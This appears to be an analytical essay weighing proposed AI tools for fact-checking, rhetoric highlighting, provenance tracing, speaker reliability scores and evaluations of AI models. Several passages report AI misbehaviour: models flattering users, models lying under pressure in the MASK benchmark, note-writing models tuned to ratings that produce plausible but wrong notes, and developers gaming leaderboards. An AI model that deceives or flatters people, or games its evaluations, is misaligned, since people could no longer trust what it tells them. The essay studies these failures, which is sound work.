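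A stricter filter would make fewer mistakes but publish fewer notes. X's deletion classifier becomes more accurate as ratings accumulate, so a sensible compromise might be to publish a note after a handful of ratings from both camps and withdraw it if later raters object. That could get a note onto a fast-spreading falsehood hours sooner, but it would still require some raters, which most websites don't have.

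The weakest assumption in the sketch is that predictions learned on one platform will hold elsewhere. A classifier can predict what X's volunteers find helpful because they have left millions of ratings. Its predictions would be much less reliable for readers of a local newspaper or a parenting forum. If nearly everyone on a site shares the same outlook, there may also be no disagreement to bridge.

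Training AI to please a predicted audience is also risky. Li and colleagues warn that AI writers optimised for helpfulness scores may learn to produce notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They may also converge on one bland style. X already trains one of its writing models on what raters found helpful. Human raters can catch some of the inaccurate notes, but a classifier trained on the same ratings would tend to miss the same errors as the writing model.

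Professional fact-checkers aren't obsolete either. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, interviewed 29 of them, who saw community notes and AI writers as complements to their work, not replacements. AI notes rely heavily on news agencies and fact-checking sites for evidence, which supports their view. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers with community notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reports that volunteers did catch politicians on Meta's platforms, but that their notes weren't always fact checks.

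### Rhetoric highlighting

A writer can mislead people without saying anything false. "Crime has doubled since the mayor took office" may be accurate if there were two burglaries last year and four this year. Community notes rarely address such claims, because few people will write and rate a note about a minor exaggeration. In Forethought's second sketch, AI would check every sentence.

The software would first split the text into claims, including those the writer only implies. In the crime sentence, the implied claim is that the mayor is to blame. Next it would fetch the relevant passages from any work the writer cites, plus background such as the actual number of burglaries. Classifiers would then look for tricks such as selective quotation, loaded language or misused statistics. The software would estimate how much each problem matters, then choose flags that are serious, clear and not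 repetitive. The reader would see a faint underline for a small issue and a coloured highlight for a bigger one, with a one-line explanation on hover.

The sketch assumes that software can distinguish manipulation from good writing. "The factory poisoned the river and killed thousands of fish" is emotionally loaded, but it may also describe exactly what happened. Forethought says early versions of the assessment technology exist but gives no figures for their accuracy. The closest evidence comes from AI notes on X, which most often go wrong by misreading tone and purpose.

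When most sentences aren't misleading, a tool needs a very low rate of false alarms to be useful. As a hypothetical example, suppose someone reads 600 sentences in an hour and 30 of them are misleading. If the software catches 80% of those, it correctly flags 24. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 570, it adds about 28 false alarms. More than half of the highlights would then be wrong, and most people would turn the software off.

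One fix is to start with a tool for writers. Forethought suggests a plug-in that warns them about ambiguous phrasing or claims that readers could misunderstand. A writer can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, whereas a false highlight on a published article is an unfair accusation in front of its readers.

Another approach is to start with citations. Forethought proposes a button that checks whether a paper says what the writer claims, and shows the claim beside the relevant passage. This is a narrower question than whether a sentence is manipulative, and the reader can check the answer. X's AI pipeline already runs some automated checks of this kind. Before a new bot may publish, X tests whether at least 95% of the bot's recent notes have working links. For posts with pictures or video, one of the models in X's own note writer compares screenshots of the post and the cited page to see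 whether they match.

A reputable source can still be irrelevant to the claim it is cited for. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer cited more reputable sites than volunteers did, and raters complained less often about missing or unreliable sources in its writing. But they complained about irrelevant sources equally often for both, in 15.9% of the less favourable ratings. A citation checker has to make sure that the page supports the claim, which appears to be harder for AI than choosing a reputable site.

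### Which texts are worth the cost?

Checking every sentence takes a lot of computing. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour with 20 sentences on each, and that the software calls a language model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens a call. That makes

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens per hour.

Forethought estimates that an hour of reading would cost a dollar or more to check, perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, and admits that five calls of this length are probably excessive. The range is wide because model prices vary widely. Its estimate for a tweet, one to ten cents for 1,000 tokens, implies a price of $10 to $100 per million tokens. For an hour of reading to cost $1, the price would have to be about 33 cents per million. Since prices keep changing, it is easiest to look up a model's current price and find the nearest row.

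| Price per million tokens | One tweet | One page | One hour of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 0.03 cents | 3 cents | $1 |
| $10 | 1 cent | $1 | $30 |
| $100 | 10 cents | $10 | $300 |

Almost nobody would pay $30 an hour to read the news. But the software only has to check a public article once, after which it can show the same highlights to everyone. The cost per reader is

tokens × price per token ÷ number of readers.

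At $10 per million tokens, a one-page article costs $1 to check, or a hundredth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it. If a check is worth one cent to each reader, it is justified once the page has 100 readers. That threshold rises to 1,000 readers at $100 per million tokens and falls to about three at 33 cents per million.

The first texts worth checking are those with many readers, such as front-page news and viral posts, and those with few readers but high stakes. A company about to sign a 20-page contract might pay $200 to check it, and a journal could do the same for a paper under review. A private email or a post on a small forum is worth checking only if the model is very cheap. Highlights tailored to each user's interests would also cost more, because the software couldn't reuse them for other readers.

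A cheap first pass would cut the cost a lot. X's small neural network discards about 83% of the posts on the longest list before the expensive models process them, but it also discards about a quarter of the posts on that list for which volunteers wrote successful notes. If a similar filter let through 17% of sentences, the cost per hour would fall from $30 to about $5. The software would miss some misleading sentences, but that seems a reasonable trade for a lot of everyday reading.

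### Provenance tracing

Sometimes a reader has no idea where a claim came from, even though it isn't obviously false or manipulative. Newspapers quote press releases, press releases summarise reports, and chatbots repeat all of them. With provenance tracing, a reader could tap on a claim and see where it originated, how it spread and how reliable each step is.

Suppose a newspaper writes, "New bus lanes have cut commuting times in the city by 20%." The software first splits this into separate claims, a step Forethought calls epistemic decomposition. One claim is that commuting times fell by 20%, and another is that the bus lanes caused the fall. The software labels both as factual claims rather than opinions, and notes that the newspaper took them from another source.

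The software then follows the citations. The newspaper links to a press release from the city, the press release mentions a consultant's report, and the report is based on a survey of 400 commuters. In the report, the 20% applies to one route at rush hour, while times across the city fell by 6%. The software also finds the same figure in a second newspaper, but that paper copied the first, so it doesn't confirm the figure. If a writer gives no source, the software has to guess the source from the wording and the dates, and should report how likely that guess is to be right.

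Finally, the software scores how much to trust each link. The newspaper reported the press release accurately, so that link scores well, but the press release dropped the words "on one route", so that link scores badly. The software ignores the second newspaper as a circular citation, and marks the report down a little because a bus company paid for it. Forethought doesn't specify a formula for combining the scores. If the software multiplied them, two good links at 0.95 and the bad one at 0.3 would give the chain a score of about 0.27. The reader would see a warning that the 20% doesn't apply to the whole city, and could click through to the page of the report that gives the real figure. The results would go into a public database, so the next person to meet the claim could get the answer with little extra work.

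Any of these steps can go wrong, and the errors add up. Forethought mentions this as a risk without putting numbers on it. Suppose the software reads each link correctly 95% of the time, which sounds fine, and a claim has six links between the reader and the original data. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole chain right is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74.

About one chain in four would contain a mistake. At 90% accuracy per link, nearly half would. To get all six links right 95% of the time, the software needs to be about 99.2% accurate on each.

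Real errors won't be fully independent. If they cluster in difficult documents, more than 74% of chains will contain no errors, but the rest may contain several. A model checking its own work may misread the same passage twice, so a different model or a human reviewer is better. If a second check caught half of the remaining errors, accuracy per link would rise to 97.5% and accuracy over six links to about 86%. Showing users every link also helps, because they can spot a bad one without having to trust the overall result.

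This problem should shrink as models improve. A harder one is that the sketch assumes claims can be traced to their sources. Many claims come from a private conversation or an anonymous official, and others from a chatbot that gives no sources. Forethought would treat unsourced AI output as weak evidence, which might push AI companies to make their systems show where answers come from. Even when sources are available online, software can't always reach them. DiResta found while building an AI note writer that many websites are hostile to bots.

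Trust scores also have gaps. Li and Bakker tried to grade the links in their sample using Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates the credibility of news sites, but it covered only 57.9% of the links in AI notes and 38.4% of those in human notes. Many of the others led to social media, where a rating for the whole site would mean little because a site like YouTube hosts universities as well as unreliable accounts. A provenance tool would therefore need to rate individual speakers too, which is what the reliability tracker is for. People will also disagree about whom to trust, so Forethought suggests that users might be able to customise the scoring.

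Forethought recognises that a complete system is hard to start, because it has many parts and makes most sense when it covers much of what people read. It therefore recommends building pieces that are useful alone, such as a record of the sources behind every claim in Wikipedia or in a large archive of scientific papers. Papers are a good place to begin because they already list their references, and their readers have a professional reason to care whether those references support the claims.

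## How would the tools rate public figures and AI systems?

Forethought's first article also proposes two tools that rate the sources of claims instead of the claims. Reliability tracking would score public figures and organisations on their past statements. Epistemic virtue evals (evaluations) would test AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation. Reliability tracking looks close to feasible for judging a long record, but the fact-checking software of 2026 still makes too many mistakes for anyone to rely on it to judge a single statement.

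### How a speaker gets a score

Forethought thinks people currently gain more from sounding confident than from being accurate. Pundits whose predictions fail make new ones. Politicians promise the impossible because voters won't remember, and chief executives oversell their AI because the hype fades before anyone holds them to their claims. Forethought wants a browser widget that shows a speaker's record and warns users if it is bad.

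The software would collect a speaker's public statements, take a sample, date each claim and classify it as a factual claim, a prediction or a promise. It would check factual claims against primary sources, predictions against what later happened, and promises against what the speaker did and when. It would then add up the scores for each kind of claim and look for patterns by topic, because someone can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. Readers could inspect the evaluations and adjust the method.

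Suppose Joan Tarrant, an invented executive, runs a company that makes self-driving taxis. The software samples 100 of Tarrant's claims.

| Kind of claim | Number | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 60 | 51 true, 6 false, 3 vague | 88% |
| Predictions about Tarrant's own products | 10 | 2 right | 20% |
| Predictions about the wider industry | 15 | 11 right | 73% |
| Promises | 15 | 6 kept on time, 4 kept late, 5 broken | 53% |

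A single average would give Tarrant 74% and hide the most useful finding, which is that Tarrant is fairly reliable about the industry but very unreliable about Tarrant's own launch dates.

One of the three vague claims is "Our cars are safer than human drivers." Forethought's best guess is that the software should take a weighted average over the plausible readings. Say there is a 50% chance that Tarrant meant fewer crashes per mile on the same streets, which is true and scores 1. There is a 30% chance that Tarrant meant fewer serious injuries, for which the data are too thin, so that reading scores 0.5. The remaining 20% goes to fewer crashes on all roads in all weather, which is false and scores 0. The claim's score is

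0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.

If the other two vague claims score 0.40 and 0.75, the three together add 1.8 points to the 51 from true claims, for a total of 52.8 out of 60, or 88%. The weights are a matter of judgement. A critic who put 50% on the all-roads reading and 20% on the same-streets reading would score the claim at 0.35. Tarrant's overall rating for facts would fall by only half a percentage point, but the change would matter a lot to anyone who clicked on that one claim.

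The scoring rule can matter more. Tarrant gets 53% for promises if a late one earns half credit and 40% if it earns nothing. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the coming year, graded 69 forecasts of its own and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its score is 57% if a partial hit earns half credit and 48% if it earns nothing.

Ten predictions are also too few to estimate Tarrant's success rate precisely. With 2 right, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%. Forethought therefore suggests looking at hundreds or even tens of thousands of claims per person, and estimates the cost at a few cents to hundreds of dollars. At 5,000 tokens per claim and $10 per million tokens, checking Tarrant's 100 claims would cost $5 and checking 10,000 would cost $500, which is a lot for one reader but not for a newspaper.

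### How accurate is automated scoring?

People have already built parts of this. Arb Research, a research firm, spent about eight person-weeks grading the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, gave one of Asimov's newspaper articles to OpenAI models from 2024. The software found 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb's readers had found, and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as the readers had. But the number of predictions it extracted from the same article varied between runs, from 6 to 17 with GPT-4o and from 12 to 17 with the more advanced o1.

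A commercial version, Calibrated, avoids judging outcomes altogether. According to Product Hunt, this leaderboard matches predictions by economists, investors and public figures to live markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on future events. It scores each prediction automatically when the market resolves, so it can only score predictions that somebody has opened a market on.

Automatic scoring can also go wrong through clerical errors. In July 2026 World Monitor (2026) published a scorecard for its own forecasts, with a careful explanation of the method. An audit in October found that the system had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once and scored others at a different probability from the one first published. World Monitor now calls the figures unreliable. Its errors put only its own reputation at risk, but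 a tracker that made the same errors would damage the reputations of the people it rated.

Checking facts is harder to automate than checking dated forecasts. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to reproduce the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that uses a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. Extra reasoning barely helped and web search helped moderately. The best model reached 0.90 when it received summaries of PolitiFact's articles, but these included the verdicts. This tests whether a model can find an existing verdict in a database, which is useful when a politician repeats an old falsehood but not when the claim is new.

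Those models are old now, and newer ones do better if they have the right evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a small test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from the AVeriTeC benchmark. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) describes AVeriTeC as claims collected from 50 fact-checking organisations, each with one of four labels. The model got 87.3% right with ideal evidence and 81.0% with none. With evidence from a crude keyword search, it got only 38.1%, far worse than with no evidence, so a tracker's search engine may matter more than its model. The 81% probably overstates the model's ability, since its training data may have included these claims and their published verdicts.

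A longer search does not solve the problem either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 31 percentage points when the software had to search full collections of documents. An agent that kept searching, making eight to eleven model calls per claim, did not clearly beat a system that made a single pass.

Forethought accepts that there would be errors but thinks builders could make them small enough to leave a meaningful signal. That is right about averages and wrong about individual verdicts. Suppose a checker is right 87% of the time and errs equally often on true and false claims. A speaker who tells the truth 95% of the time gets a score of 83%, and one who tells it 80% of the time gets 72%. The order is correct, although the gap has shrunk. But consider the claims that the checker marks as false in the more honest speaker's record. The share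 of these that are actually true is

(0.95 × 0.13) ÷ (0.95 × 0.13 + 0.05 × 0.87) ≈ 0.74.

Three out of four accusations against an honest person would be mistaken. The checker would have to be about 99.4% accurate to get that down to one in ten.

People would believe many of those accusations. In two experiments with 705 Americans in total, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) found that people changed their minds about headlines after an AI fact-check even when the check was wrong or inconclusive.

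Even average ratings are reliable only if the errors are spread evenly across the people being rated. If a checker makes more mistakes about one party's claims, its ranking of politicians will be wrong, and more data won't fix it. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources cited by search-enabled models had a strong liberal slant, which could cause this kind of error.

The tracker also needs a fair sample, drawn from everything a person has said. Published fact-checks don't provide one, because fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful. *Fact-check?* (2026) found that only 8.0% of 118,112 claims checked by 39 organisations were rated true. By comparison, X's chatbot Grok, which answers whatever users ask about, rated 51.4% of posts true when it gave a true or false answer. Ratings built from fact-checks would make a politician whom fact-checkers watch closely look much less honest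 than one they ignore.

### Disputed facts, deleted posts and dull statements

On controversial subjects, Forethought would let users pick the sources they trust, or have the software mark the claim as controversial. Suppose 12 of Tarrant's 60 facts are in dispute, and Tarrant earned 45 of the 48 points on the rest. A user whose sources side with Tarrant on all 12 would see a score of 95%, while a user whose sources side against Tarrant would see 75%. Both might be happy with the tool, but it was meant to give Tarrant a single public record, and it would no longer do that. Leaving out the disputed claims gives 94%, but it also lets speakers avoid a bad score by getting their allies to dispute the facts. The best display is probably the 94% with the range from 75% to 95% beside it.

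Speakers might also delete statements that later make them look bad. Forethought proposes tracking who deletes what, which an archive with timestamps can do. But penalizing deletion would be a mistake, because removing a false statement means fewer people see it, as happened when Senator Ted Cruz's tweet with the false claim about the Boston protest video disappeared. The original statement should keep its bad score, and a speaker who openly corrects it should get some credit back.

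Dull statements are a bigger problem, since anyone can get a perfect record by predicting only near-certain events, such as the sun rising. Forethought suggests a separate score for saying interesting things, but the software would then need a way to measure interest. For predictions, it would be better to compare the speaker with what everyone else expected. If a market gives an event a 95% chance and an analyst does too, the analyst has added nothing. If the market is at 30%, the analyst says 60% and the event happens, the analyst's Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 against the market's (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and the difference of 0.33 is the analyst's credit for being informative. However, pundits rarely state probabilities. Spicer considers Brier scores inappropriate for ordinary texts for this kind of reason, and a tracker that turned "almost certainly" into 95% would be attributing a number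 to the speaker that they never gave.

### Could a rated person sue?

To guard against lawsuits, Forethought advises being very open about the method and making clear that the tool only reports its results. This should help with overall ratings. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that extended it, public figures who sue for defamation in the United States have to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. American courts also protect opinions, and the word "unreliable" above a calculation that anyone can inspect looks a lot like an opinion.

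It helps less with individual verdicts. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can be defamatory if it implies a false statement of fact. "Tarrant lied about the crash figures" clearly does. England is riskier for publishers. Under the Defamation Act 2013, claimants must show serious harm, but the publisher must then prove that the statement was true or establish another defence, such as honest opinion.

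AI companies have so far been able to defend themselves by warning users about errors, but a reliability tracker would lack that defense. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT generated a false claim that a radio host stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT can be wrong. People would use a tracker to find out whom to believe, so a similar warning would undercut the product. An operator who publishes "false" marks against honest speakers, knowing that most of those marks are mistakes, will also have trouble claiming to have been careful.

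A cautious operator could publish only the averages and have a person review any specific accusation. Keeping a full record of how the software reached each verdict would also help. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that keeps such a record, so anyone can trace a verdict to the stored answers and source passages behind it. Some of Forethought's suggested first customers also face less legal risk. For example, a company that tracks whose internal forecasts come true isn't publishing the results, and its forecasts often include dates and numbers.

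### Testing AI systems

AI systems are easier to examine than people, because a tester can ask them the same question a thousand times and change one detail. Forethought wants an open set of tests with regular public rankings. It would write them for journalists and others whose opinions spread, since it doesn't expect most people to look at them.

The basic method is the flip test. To test whether an OpenAI model favours OpenAI, a tester could describe a safety lapse at OpenAI in half the runs and the same lapse at Google in the rest. If the model rates the lapse as serious in 60% of the OpenAI runs and 80% of the Google runs, the 20-point gap measures how much it favours OpenAI. A sycophancy test flips the user's view instead, for example by submitting the same business plan as "my plan" and as "my rival's plan" and comparing the praise. The method works well when the two cases are equivalent.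 In politics they often aren't, because one side may have better evidence on a given question, and a model that treated both sides identically would then be wrong.

Calibration tests average the Brier score over a set of N questions:

B = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²,

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose three models each answer the same ten questions, and seven of the events happen. The first model says 90% every time and scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25, exactly what it would have got by always saying 50%. The second says 70% every time and scores 0.21. The third says 90% for six of the events that happen and 40% for the other four questions, and scores 0.09. Only the third can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

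These scores mean little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. As a rough reference, *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) gives 0.2 to 0.3 for people and 0.1 to 0.2 for prediction markets. ForecastBench, a public leaderboard whose results Epoch AI republishes, adjusts scores for difficulty and converts them to a scale where 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect.

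Forethought would also reward clarity and, where the user needs it, thoroughness. It would penalise answers that hedge so much that they make no definite claim. The strictest test is for "pedantic mode", a setting in which the AI avoids sentences that a careful reader could take to mean something false. The tester's software extracts every claim such a reader might find in the answer and checks each one against sources. "Postal ballots must arrive by election day" fails, because some American states accept ballots that arrive later. To pass, the model has to name the state, the year and the exceptions. Hardly anyone would want to chat this way, but it would suit a lawyer or a program that builds on the answer.

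AI models still add claims that the documents they are given don't support. *GauntletScore* cites an October 2026 leaderboard that measures how often this happens, called the hallucination rate. For the latest models from four leading American companies, the rate ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%.

### What tests of election answers found

In June, ahead of the 2026 US midterms, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on voters' questions about ten states. Their study, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, was for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the ordinary questions in English and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four models did so for 61% to 66%. Across all six models, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in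 Spanish. The models did better with leading questions built on false claims about elections, and none endorsed more than 4% of those claims.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a harsher study by Forum AI, which evaluates AI models with experts' help. Forum AI's researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. The headline figures from the two studies range from 12% to 90%, largely because the testers counted different things as failures.

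| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of election answers |
|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues (English) | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues (English) | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

A partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet could count against an answer, according to Anchor Change, a newsletter by one of Forum AI's experts. A journalist who reported only the 90% figure would lead readers to think that chatbots are nearly always wrong about elections, which neither study found. Any public ranking of AI systems should print its definition of failure next to the number.

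Companies also dispute the conditions of such tests. Quartz reported that after a 2024 election study, a Meta spokesperson complained that the researchers had "analyzed the wrong Meta product" because Llama 2 was for developers and the public would not use it to ask about elections.

The objection is reasonable, because developers add instructions and filters to their consumer apps. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own work, where they queried five of their six models through developer interfaces. Repeating a test on the consumer product would settle the matter. If the results are comparable, missing safeguards can't explain much of the error rate. Testers could avoid the argument by using the consumer product from the start. They could also ask each question more than once, since chatbots can give different answers to the same question and de la Fuente and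 colleagues asked each one only once.

### Bias, flattery and honesty

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published tests of political bias in AI models. Anthropic's *Measuring Political Bias in Claude* (November 2025) is a flip test with 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a left-wing policy and one for an essay defending its right-wing counterpart. It rated Claude Opus 4.1 even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. OpenAI's *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 questions, some neutral and some politically loaded. It found about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in OpenAI's earlier models and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any bias. These results deserve some suspicion because each company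 tested its own models, though Anthropic published a result in which two rivals scored slightly higher.

Outside researchers have found that chatbots' answers depend on who is asking and when. Fortune (2025) covered a study of 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 US election, in which the traits that models associated with each candidate shifted over the campaign. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has since studied how answers vary between users, but considers it too early to draw conclusions about systematic bias.

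Giving different users different answers can be a form of flattery. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, uploaded a video of a school board forum and asked an AI which candidates best matched his values. Rand was satisfied with the advice but warned that AI tends to mirror its users' biases.

The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that praised users for almost anything. OpenAI admitted that its pre-launch tests had looked good but that none of them tracked sycophancy, which is a strong argument for having such tests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. Users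 therefore can't be relied on to reject a flattering product, and a company that optimises for their approval will tend to make it more flattering.

Honesty differs from accuracy, since a model can know the truth and say something else. For *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first asked models neutral questions to find out what they believed, then pressured them to say the opposite, for instance by having them speak for a company with something to hide. Many leading models lied, and larger models knew more but were not more honest, so models may keep lying under pressure even as they get smarter.

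### Would developers train to the test?

AI companies would train their models to pass these tests, and to some extent Forethought wants them to. Its first argument for the tests is that developers get the behaviour they can measure. If a company trains a model on thousands of flip tests and the model stops flattering people, the test has worked. Training on the tests becomes a problem when it raises a model's score without improving its behaviour.

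One precedent is Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. A company that does this and publishes only the best result will get a higher score by luck, even if all 27 versions are equally good.

Forethought's remedy is to change the tests from time to time. This conflicts with its wish for an open set of tests, since anything public can end up in a model's training data. De la Fuente and colleagues published all their questions, which lets others check the work, but a developer could correct those particular answers without improving the model's answers about the rest of the country's election rules. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and the retired questions while keeping the current ones secret. Changing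 the questions would make scores from different years hard to compare, so the testers should also keep a small secret set unchanged from year to year.

Calibration is the easiest virtue to test without developers training their models on the answers, because testers can ask about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench does. Tests for flattery and political slant have no similar safeguard, so testers will have to keep writing new cases.

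## Would cheap checking make honesty the best policy?

Forethought expects its checking tools to help mostly by changing what people are willing to say. A card that corrects a false claim helps whoever reads it, but a politician who expects the card to appear may never make the claim. If enough speakers hold back in this way, even people who never use the tools will hear fewer lies.

The argument assumes that a society can settle into one of two states. In a high-honesty equilibrium, nearly everything people say publicly under their own names is honest. People frown on lies and often think a suspicious claim is worth investigating, so honesty is generally the best policy. In a low-honesty equilibrium, lies are so common that hardly anyone punishes them, so people keep lying. Each state sustains itself because nobody gains much by being the exception. Forethought compares this to corruption,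 where an official who refuses bribes just ends up poorer if all the others take them, but risks their career by taking one if hardly any others do.

Forethought thinks honest societies are less likely to suffer a catastrophe, because unscrupulous people would find it harder to gain power by manipulating what others believe. Society could also see more easily which activities risk disaster, and fix the incentives behind them. Forethought says a healthy information environment should even help with dangers nobody has thought of yet, a claim that is plausible but nearly impossible to test.

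Forethought also thinks timing matters. When a technology changes how people interact, it is unusually uncertain which state a society will end up in, so good tools released at the right moment could determine which one it reaches.

### When does lying pay?

Forethought doesn't quantify any of this. The model below uses invented values to show what must be true for the argument to hold, and Forethought did not propose it.

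Suppose a speaker gains g from a lie. The chance that somebody detects the lie is p, and L is the reputation the speaker would lose if everyone then punished it. Only honest people punish lies, and they make up a share h of the population. The speaker lies if

g > p × L × h.

Suppose g is 1 and L is 5. If p is 0.1, the expected loss is at most 0.5, even when everybody else is honest. People always do better by lying, so only the low-honesty state can last. If p rises to 0.4, the expected loss becomes 2h, which exceeds the gain when h is above 0.5. People then do better by being honest, so more of them become honest and h climbs towards 1. If h is below 0.5, they still do better by lying, and h sinks towards 0.

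So a society in which 20% of people are honest stays dishonest when p rises from 0.1 to 0.4, although its lies are four times as likely to be detected. This increase makes honesty stable only in a society that is already fairly honest. Even perfect detection wouldn't make a society honest if fewer than 20% of its people were honest to begin with, because too few people would care about what the checkers found.

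False accusations make things worse, since honesty no longer guarantees a clean record. If the checker wrongly accuses honest speakers with probability f, lying adds only p − f to the chance of punishment, and the honest share has to exceed

h = g ÷ ((p − f) × L).

With p at 0.4 and f at 0.1, that is 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67.

| Chance of catching a lie | Chance of accusing an honest speaker | Honest share needed |
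|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | Lying always pays |
| 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 67% |
| 87% | 13% | 27% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% |

The fourth row is a checker that examines every statement and is right 87% of the time. It could deter lies for a while, but people would stop caring about its accusations once they noticed how many were mistaken, so L would fall. Once L was below about 1.35, a person would gain from lying even if everyone else were honest. A checker therefore needs a very low rate of false accusations to keep a society honest for long.

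### Do politicians lie less when they fear a fact-check?

The best-known test took place before the 2012 US elections. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) randomly assigned 1,169 legislators from states with a local PolitiFact affiliate to three groups. One group received three letters about how a bad rating could damage their reputations and election chances, with examples of "Pants on Fire" verdicts. Another received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the third received nothing.

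During the campaign, PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of statements by 1.3% of the legislators who got the warnings and 2.8% of the others. The warned legislators didn't get less press coverage, so they probably hadn't just started saying less. The letters made legislators think more about checking without changing how much of it went on, so in the model's terms the experiment raised the p that speakers had in mind.

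The result is encouraging but fragile. It rests on 27 legislators, 5 of whom had received the warning. Nyhan and Reifler used one-sided tests, which count only evidence that the letters helped. On a two-sided test, the combined result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also counted public criticism, not false statements, and most false statements by state legislators probably attract none.

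A newer experiment in Italy measured what politicians said. In *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's leading fact-checking organisation, and followed 55 mid-rank members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021. In each of ten weeks, they randomly picked one politician who had said something false the week before, then one of that politician's false statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter.

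The ten politicians had averaged 0.67 incorrect statements a week. After a fact-check, they made about 0.38 fewer than they otherwise would have, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. Some of this drop is probably luck, because a politician picked after a bad week tends to do better the next week anyway. Politicians who had also said something false that week but were not drawn for a check improved too, though on average by less than half as much. When Mattozzi and colleagues compared the checked politicians only with others who had been eligible that week, the estimated drop was 0.27.

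But the number of correct statements barely changed. The politicians made fewer statements overall, and a larger share of the remaining ones were too vague to verify. The model above leaves out the option of being vague. If a vague insinuation gains the speaker 0.3 and nobody can ever prove it false, it beats an honest statement that gains nothing, however good the checkers are and however honest everyone else is. Forethought's tools would partly address this, since rhetoric highlighting would flag insinuations and the reliability tracker would score vague claims on their plausible readings. However, these judgements are also the hardest for software to make.

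The Italian experiment raises another doubt about deterrence. Forethought hopes that speakers will behave better because somebody could catch them, but the researchers found improvement only in politicians whom Pagella Politica had caught. Those politicians' party colleagues and fellow committee members didn't detectably change, even though the researchers ran online adverts around the parliament building to publicize the fact-checks. The comparison would have missed an effect that made all 55 politicians equally careful. It also doesn't show what Italian politics would be like without fact-checkers, since every politician in the study already faced some risk of a check.

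Mattozzi and colleagues suspect that each further fact-check hurts a politician more than the last. Politicians who had received a negative fact-check in the previous year seemed to respond more strongly than those who hadn't. If they are right, L grows with a speaker's record, which helps the case for reliability tracking because a tracker shows people the earlier offences.

### What do people do after a Community Note?

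Many people delete a post on X once a fact-checking note appears publicly on it. University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* describes a study of 264,600 X posts from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers compared posts whose notes scored just high enough for X to show them with posts whose notes just missed, so the two groups should be very similar apart from the public note. Users were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public. Verified users were especially quick to delete, which fits the researchers' view that users are protecting their reputations.

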